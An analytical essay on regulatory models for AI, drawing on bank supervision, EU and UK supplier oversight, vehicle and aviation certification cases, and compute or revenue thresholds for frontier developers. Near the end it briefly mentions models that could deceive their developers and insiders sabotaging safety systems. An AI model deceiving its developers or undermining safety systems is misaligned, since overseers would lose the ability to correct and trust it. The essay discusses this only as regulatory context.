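A scorecard makes the letter easy to write. If an applicant loses 40 points for a missed payment, 25 for high card balances and 5 for a short time in their job, the bank ranks the losses and reports the biggest. A language model has no points to rank, and the reasons it gives may not be the real ones, as with clinical decision support software. One solution is to have the language model extract the facts from the documents and a scorecard make the decision. The bank can then give the exact reasons for the decision, even if one of the extracted facts is wrong.

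The letter can reveal mistakes that monitoring default figures cannot. When the loan assistant drops a "not", the applicant gets a letter saying that they missed a payment. They know they did not, and they can complain. This safeguard is weak, though, because the applicant has to read the letter and dispute it, and the bank has to see a pattern in a handful of complaints.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC holds that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, although AI's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. Giving a false reason for an outcome, or none, breaks the law, so it probably still gives an examiner grounds for a matter requiring attention, whereas careless testing may not.

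European data protection law can apply to the supplier as well. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company itself makes an automated decision about a person when lenders draw strongly on its score.

### What the invented bank cannot check

Two companies, the vendor and the developer, stand between the bank and the training data for its loan assistant. The April guidance's section on bought-in models is the nearest thing to a standard, although the guidance excludes language models. The agencies accept there that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design, the data behind it and how well it performs, and to keep checking that it suits the purpose.

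The bank can at least test the assistant's outputs. It could run 1,000 old loan files through the assistant and compare the results with what the files contain. Even if it found no errors, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true error rate at about three divided by the number of tests, or 0.3%. At 50,000 applications a year, that could mean up to 150 wrong files. The results apply to new loan files only if the old ones resemble them, including in length.

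Purpose is harder to validate. Validation begins from a statement of what a model is for, and the agencies warn that using a model beyond that adds uncertainty and risk. But a loan officer can ask the assistant to value a house, draft a letter to a customer in arrears or summarise a divorce settlement, and nobody can validate every such use in advance. The bank can narrow the range of uses by blocking some requests, limiting which files the assistant can open and requiring a person to approve certain outputs. The supervisor can then check that these limits hold. According to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), the OCC's May 2026 risk report listed a lack of explainability and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems with advanced AI, while also expecting that banks might use it more for material financial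 decisions.

The bank's rivals may also use the same model. The agencies ask each bank to consider its aggregate risk, for example where several of its models depend on the same data, but a bank's inventory covers only the models it uses itself. If five lenders build on one developer's model, an applicant with an awkwardly worded file could be refused by all five for the same false reason, and each lender would see only its own refusal. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the suppliers firms named, up from 18% two years earlier.

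### Supplier rules in the United States

The oldest answer is to make the bank police its suppliers. Under the current American guidance, from 2023, a bank should investigate a supplier before signing, secure suitable rights in the contract and monitor the supplier afterwards. In September 2026 the agencies proposed a shorter replacement, described in Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. But examiners would defer more to a bank's reasonable judgment, and a bank could accept a supplier that withheld some information if other factors made up for it. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

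The most promising part for AI is that banks could pool their checks through a consortium or rely on work by outside auditors. Five lenders using one model could then jointly pay for one thorough test. The allowance for suppliers that withhold information is less welcome, because a large developer has little reason to share it with a small bank that must accept its terms or go without.

American supervisors can also examine suppliers directly. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine a service that an outside company performs for a bank as though the bank performed it. On the day of the September proposal, the agencies also moved to supervise more closely the "core providers", which run the basic ledgers of many smaller banks. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the agencies said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency.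 Since this is so even after decades of dealing with them, banks are unlikely to see further into a language model. Credit unions, which are customer-owned lenders, are in a weaker position because their federal supervisor has no power to examine technology suppliers. In 2025 the GAO repeated this point and asked Congress to grant the power.

### Critical suppliers in the EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Each firm must manage its own technology risks, put certain terms in its supplier contracts and keep a register of those contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to find suppliers that the whole sector depends on, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. They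 weigh how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical work, and how easily the customers could replace it.

The European Supervisory Authorities published the first list of critical suppliers, with 19 names, on 18 November 2025. It covers large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP among them. One of the authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate, but it cannot order the supplier to follow a recommendation. If the supplier ignores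 one, national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using the service, but the more the banks depend on it, the less believable that threat becomes.

Supervisors' control over the cloud providers could also be limited because many of the companies are American and the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries, as Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. Still, supervisors have good reason to look beyond the banks, because outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*.

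In Britain, a 2023 statute lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make and enforce rules for it, gather information and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). The first four suppliers, the regional companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under oversight on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They must follow six fundamental rules much like the principles that bind financial firms (Pinsent Masons, *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*). Regulators can also require them to rehearse failures, report incidents in stages and submit to reviews by outside experts (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The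 banks keep all their own duties towards suppliers. From 2027 they will also have to tell regulators more about whom they rely on (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*).

Neither regime has yet designated a company that specialises in developing AI models. Google and Microsoft do develop models, but both regimes designated them because so many financial firms run on their clouds. When a bank rents a language model through one of those clouds, financial supervisors oversee the cloud provider but may not oversee the company that trained the model.

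This may change soon. At a Paris conference on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under DORA's direct oversight as financial firms grew more dependent on them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. A cloud outage in October 2025 had already hit many financial firms, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recounts. The Committee welcomed the first four designations in July and said the government might need to name specific AI firms as their use spread, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

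Designation would help more with interruptions to a service than with errors in a model's output. Both regimes are about resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and how fast it recovers from a breakdown or a cyberattack. A model can drop a "not" from a long document without any interruption to the service. A designated developer would have to plan for outages and report them, but it is much less clear that it would have to report that its model often misreads loan files.

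### How well the licence travels

The main advantage of supervising the organisation is that oversight continues when an AI system is put to a new use. If the hypothetical bank moves its assistant from loan applications to debt collection, the same examiners can ask the same managers why they thought it was ready. Nobody has to decide whether the assistant is now a different product, or whether the vendor marketed it for that use.

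That benefit depends on supervisors having the time, skill and legal backing to ask, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether they do is mixed. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage in monitoring the financial sector's use of AI and lacked good data on it. The Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said that by October 2026 banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. In the United States, though, agencies have given up some of their means of acting on AI risks just as they have begun to pay them more attention, so an examiner can ask better questions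 about the loan assistant than a year ago but has less power to require changes.

This approach also depends on the organisation holding a licence. An American company that lends without taking deposits may have only a state lending licence and lighter supervision, though it must still give reasons for a refusal because that duty applies to anyone who lends. The taxi fleet has no supervisor who reviews how it tests software. The developer has no financial licence, and the rules that some governments now apply to AI companies as companies are separate from financial supervision. So if the bank's examiners traced the missing "not" back to the model, they could make the bank stop using the assistant, but they could not make the developer retrain the model and would have no duty to warn the hospital.

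## Approving the vehicle and licensing the operator: transport

Transport authorities both approve products, as the FDA does, and license companies, as banking supervisors do. An airliner cannot carry paying passengers until an authority has approved its design and, separately, the airline that flies it. This combination is appealing for AI because some faults lie in the technology and others in how an organisation uses it. Four failures since 2018 show how far one layer of oversight makes up for another.

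### Certificates in aviation

In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues four main certificates, and European authorities issue close equivalents.

| Certificate | Who holds it | What the authority examines |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The company that designed the aircraft | The design, through calculations, ground tests and test flights |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer | Whether the factory can build every copy to the approved design |
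| Airworthiness certificate | The owner of one particular aircraft | Whether that aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly |
| Air operator certificate | The airline | Training, maintenance, procedures and managers |

Pilots and mechanics also need personal licences. The airworthiness certificate passes to the buyer when an aircraft is sold, but the buyer must have its own operator certificate.

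Aviation law also covers companies that modify aircraft. A company that wants to convert a passenger jet designed by another firm into a freighter must obtain a supplemental type certificate by showing that the altered aircraft still meets the standards, and it is then responsible for the alteration. This works because engineers can calculate which parts a new cargo door will weaken. But retraining a language model on doctors' notes can change its answers on subjects the notes don't cover, so a modifier would find it much harder to identify what needs retesting.

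If a fault appears in an aircraft type already in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which every operator of that type must obey. National registers list each aircraft and its owner, so the authority knows whom to tell. No one keeps such a register for copies of a model with open weights.

### Selling a car

European countries approve each new type of car before it can be sold. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of any EU member state, a designated laboratory tests the car, and the authority checks that the factory can keep building cars to the same specification. The approval then holds across the EU. One weakness is that manufacturers can choose the authority and pay the laboratory. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected a laboratory test and cut emissions during it, which American researchers and regulators exposed in 2015. Since 2020,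 EU law has allowed the European Commission to test cars itself, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a new car meets the federal safety standards, and no authority approves it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some cars after they go on sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair every affected car free of charge, even if the car meets all the standards. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and, if the manufacturer resists, order a recall.

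The Cybercab, a Tesla taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows how much self-certification leaves to the manufacturer. Tesla certified the car itself and began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Among other things, the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards did not apply to a car without those controls.

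### Permits for driverless services

American states traditionally license the driver and leave vehicle safety standards to the federal government. When software does the driving, each state decides what, if anything, should replace the driving licence. In California a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test driverless cars and another to deploy them, plus permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. A 2024 law lets Californian police, from July 2026, send the company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. Texas required no special permit until legislators voted in 2025 to introduce one.

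### Britain's two duty-holders

Britain regulates both the vehicle and the operator under a single statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, it must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The safety principles that guide this decision must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

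An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software company, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle drives itself for only part of a journey, the person in the driver's seat is not liable for its driving during that part, but must take over when prompted. If nobody on board is ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns and other problems. The same company can be both the authorised entity and the operator.

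Some failures will be hard to assign. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road, many of them waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. Under the British scheme, the self-driving entity would be responsible if the cars should have coped on their own, and the operator would be responsible if it had too few staff to answer them, though an investigator might well blame both.

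The Act also makes it a crime for either company to withhold safety information from the government or give it false information, and for anyone to market a car as self-driving if the government has not authorised it. Most of this has yet to take effect. In June 2025 the government scheduled the full scheme for the second half of 2027 and brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services, under a separate permit, to spring 2026.

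### Auditing the manufacturer's safety management

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulations move part of the examination from the car to its manufacturer.

The manufacturer must have a safety management system, the procedures, responsibilities and records it uses to find and deal with hazards for as long as the driving system is in use. Outside auditors check the safety management system. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, an argument that the driving system can handle the whole driving task safely, backed by evidence from simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. Each vehicle must record safety data,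 and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting on performance after sale. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs records that, at a session in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. No test track can reproduce every situation on the road. Unlike the FDA's Pre-Cert appraisals, the UN audit is in addition to vehicle approval, so a well-run company still has to make a safety case for each driving system. The weak point is likely to be the auditor, who has to find the gaps in an argument that the manufacturer wrote.

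The forum adopted the rules in two legal forms. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including EU members, Britain and Japan. Under the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July, these countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth do. It therefore cannot come into force before about the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected it to do so after roughly a month. A parallel "global technical regulation" is for countries that include the United States and China. Each must put it through its own rule-making process, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained before the vote.

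### Boeing 737 MAX: the manufacturer checks itself

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down in those conditions. It relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly. Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The FAA group that set pilot training left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines' manuals did not explain it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the group about the low-speed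 extension. A jury later acquitted one of them, the only person prosecutors charged.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. The FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 a faulty sensor again triggered MCAS, this time on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died. China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other countries had done so.

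The design approval missed the fault, and airlines and pilots could not make up for it because they knew only what the manufacturer had told them. A grounding order finally stopped the flights. Separate certificates protect less than they seem to when every certificate-holder relies on one company's account of the product. A hospital that knows a language model only through its vendor's documents is in a similar position to the airlines.

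Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. By then the FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It returned some of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

### Cruise: a permit lost over a missing fact

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

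Cruise's staff met the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to show all of it but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted playback, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

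On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the safety of the vehicles and saying that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Without the permits Cruise could not run driverless cars anywhere in California, whatever a later engineering inquiry might conclude. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Action on the vehicles themselves came afterwards, in November, when Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaves after a crash.

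This is a strong case for operator permits, because a regulator that cannot trust a company's reports should be able to stop it without first proving a defect. Using the permit this way depended on luck, though, because the DMV had no independent view of the crash and might not have heard about the dragging. Federal penalties took longer and were small for a company of that size. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports, and in November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

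### Tesla: did the recall work?

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver must stay alert and ready to act. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which drivers had apparently stopped paying attention. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. The recall covered about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. Tesla updated their software over the air to make the warnings more prominent and tighten the controls on drivers' attention.

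Self-certification did not catch the problem before sale because no federal standard covered how such a system should keep a driver attentive. The recall power still covered it, because American law expects a design to deal with misuse that the manufacturer could foresee. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse appeared to play a part.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 25 April 2024, into whether the recall remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and gives several reasons to doubt the remedy. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's early tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily turn it off. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems but had not made them part of the recall.

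The inquiry has no published outcome. The latest document on the public file appears to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024), which in August of that year gave Tesla more time to answer some of the questions. The update had been installed in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers now pay more attention, which NHTSA has left open.

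A separate inquiry covers Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also needs an attentive driver. NHTSA is examining whether the system detects when glare, fog or dust has blinded its cameras and warns the driver in time. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 because of crash reports that manufacturers must file, and moved it to a more detailed stage in March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

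### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that others had done the same. The Austin school district documented 19 such cases with cameras on its buses and asked Waymo to stop running cars while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply with the district's request and whether it planned a recall.

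By then the company had sent a software fix to the whole fleet, between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on 2 December to call this a recall, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Illegal passes were probably more frequent, because a citation depends on somebody recording the car. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, says the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. It is examining an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the fix.

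On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents reported in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when the update reached the last car. The new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Both statements can be true if a later update fixed the problem after the first did not.

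The recall worked as the law intends, but the fault still remained for a while. A school district with its own cameras and no reason to play down the problem revealed the pattern more clearly than Waymo's monitoring or any permit did. Texas had no permit to suspend at the time, so the district could only make requests.

### An assistant in the car or the dispatch office

Each of those failures involved software that steers a vehicle or controls an aircraft's pitch, but general-purpose models are entering transport through less critical equipment. Volkswagen began adding ChatGPT to its cars' voice assistant in 2024, and Tesla added the chatbot Grok to its cars in 2025. Suppose a carmaker builds the invented developer's model into such an assistant, which then leaves out the word "not" when reading a police notice aloud, and the driver heads for a closed bridge.

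European type approval would probably not catch this. The authority examines brakes, steering, lights and other listed features. Under UN rules from 2021, it also examines how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity and software updates. It might therefore ask whether a hacker could reach the brakes through the assistant, but it has no test for whether the assistant reads a notice correctly. If the developer changed the model on its own servers, the software in the car might not change, which could leave the carmaker with no update to assess.

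The EU AI Act does not fill the gap. Most of its high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI safety components in cars, aircraft and trains. Instead, the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes detailed rules under the EU's laws for those sectors. This avoids two sets of checks on a driving system, but a voice assistant that only talks is unlikely to count as a safety component under the Act or the sector laws. Its supplier would mainly have to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and the model's provider would still have separate duties for general-purpose models.

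American defect law is broader, because it covers anything in the car that creates an unreasonable risk. In December 2021 Tesla stopped letting people play video games on the front screen of a moving car after NHTSA opened an inquiry into the distraction. NHTSA could also act against an assistant that kept sending drivers to closed roads, but only after the car was on sale. If the driver used the same assistant on a phone, NHTSA's powers would be much less certain.

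No vehicle certificate covers the taxi fleet's dispatch assistant, which runs in an office. The fleet may need an operator's licence from a local authority, which can consider software when it decides on the licence. In November 2019 Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because a change to its systems had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carry passengers on at least 14,000 trips. A court granted a new licence in 2020, after Uber made changes. But that problem concerned who was driving, which the authority already cared about. A taxi licensing officer has no obvious reason to test how an assistant summarises police notices, and the driver who crosses the bridge would probably get the penalty.

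Airlines have a stronger arrangement for the same job. In the United States, a flight dispatcher must hold a personal FAA certificate and shares responsibility with the captain for planning and releasing the flight. If a language model drafted the plan and left out a "not", two licensed people would still have to check and approve it, and the airline's certificate would depend partly on how well the airline had trained them. These checks protect the flight because the two people are independent of the model. The protection would be weaker if both read the same AI summary instead of the original notice.

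## Regulating the developer: thresholds on models or on companies

The invented bank's examiners have no authority over the developer whose model drops the "not". A law aimed at developers could give some regulator that authority. It would need a threshold that separates a company whose model serves millions of people from a student training a small one on a laptop. Lawmakers have mostly based the threshold either on a property of the model, nearly always the computation used to train it, or on a property of the company, such as its annual revenue or research spending.

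Training computation is an appealing threshold partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For example, 25,000 chips averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second each would together perform 10^19 operations a second, reaching 10^25 operations after about 12 days and 10^26 after about 116. Revenue is even easier to measure, since accountants already calculate it, but it indicates little about what the company has built.

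### The figures in force

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold of 10^25 operations belongs in the systemic-risk category, though the provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the category. According to Bullock and colleagues' *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), the Commission would weigh factors such as a model's training data, benchmark scores and number of users, and it can move the threshold as technology improves.

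American laws use a figure ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government at 10^26, with a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used the number in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans against mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

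An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped that clause and covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The early version would have covered later models that were capable but cheap to train, which the final version exempted however much computation they used. A retrained copy of a covered model also counted if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

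A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which has applied since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also has annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also publish, and follow, a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

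New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to a summary on JD Supra. It also covered some smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation. An amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The Act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)), so the invented hospital, bank and vendors would have no obligations under it.

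Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Test of the model | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None |
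| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | None |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, which adds duties |

California and New York therefore combine the two triggers, but they apply the company test only to developers that have already met the model test. A business with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under either law until it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. If computation turns out to be a bad guide to danger, the revenue test does not correct for that.

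### A trigger of $1 billion

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose dropping the model test. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research to develop AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. They offer the figure as an illustration, and lawmakers could change it or count only spending on computing.

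They argue that basing the threshold on the company avoids having to define a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and change the software around them, so a law that requires a report on each "new" model has to specify which of these changes count. Under a company rule, the developer could report at fixed intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. It would also report any decision likely to add substantial risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

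Their case has four main premises, and the evidence since 2025 supports some better than others.

### Is computation a good proxy?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. It had trained o1 to work through a problem before replying, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models of this kind also do better when they get more time to think, so some of their ability comes from computation that the developer or a customer runs after training.

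Measuring the computation used to train a model is also difficult. Developers use one model to write training material for the next, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation used to produce that material should count towards the total. They ask the same about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that might continue learning after release. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning and other later modifications in the total. Other states may count differently, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to choose the most favourable method.

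*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is better evidence than o1-mini because it comes from a developer with access to the real figures. In this December 2026 post, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An Anthropic employee later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". If one of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but it need not publish a transparency report on a model below the threshold, even one that led the field on release.

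Fixed compute thresholds become less reliable over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's 10^26 model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, the biggest companies keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold can miss a small, dangerous model and still catch a large one that has become ordinary.

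Other ways of measuring the model also have problems. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own safety risks.

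Lawmakers could instead make regulation depend on whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as skill at deceiving its developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. Experts also disagree about how to measure them, and much of the point of early regulation is to find out how.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are largely right on this premise, though a bad proxy for danger can still be a useful first filter. Nobody has to test a model to know that it used 10^26 operations, and a developer knows early whether it will cross the threshold. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That supports looking at the computing a company buys for all its work, because a year of experiments may explain a model's abilities better than its final training run does.

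### Risks outside the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's second premise is that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one can act by itself but lacks knowledge of sensitive biology, and a weaker one has that knowledge.

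They also worry about what developers do with models before selling them, if they sell them at all. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the research organisation METR, describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers unreleased models. On the report's cut-off date of 15 July, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. A rule that applies only once a model is sold would not have covered it.

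But a law can use a model threshold to decide whom it covers and still regulate the company. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and it protects employees who report dangers. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to secure both the model and the equipment that holds it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this combination would bring many of the benefits they want and call it a sensible intermediate step. Their examples are therefore a good argument about what the regulator should examine, but much weaker support for using spending to decide which companies the law covers.

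### A handful of companies

The third premise is that only five to ten American companies build frontier models. A small group suits a government with few technical staff, and a high spending threshold exempts start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the group to change more slowly than the models do.

One objection is that a company could avoid the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that such a split would be obvious in so small an industry. SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

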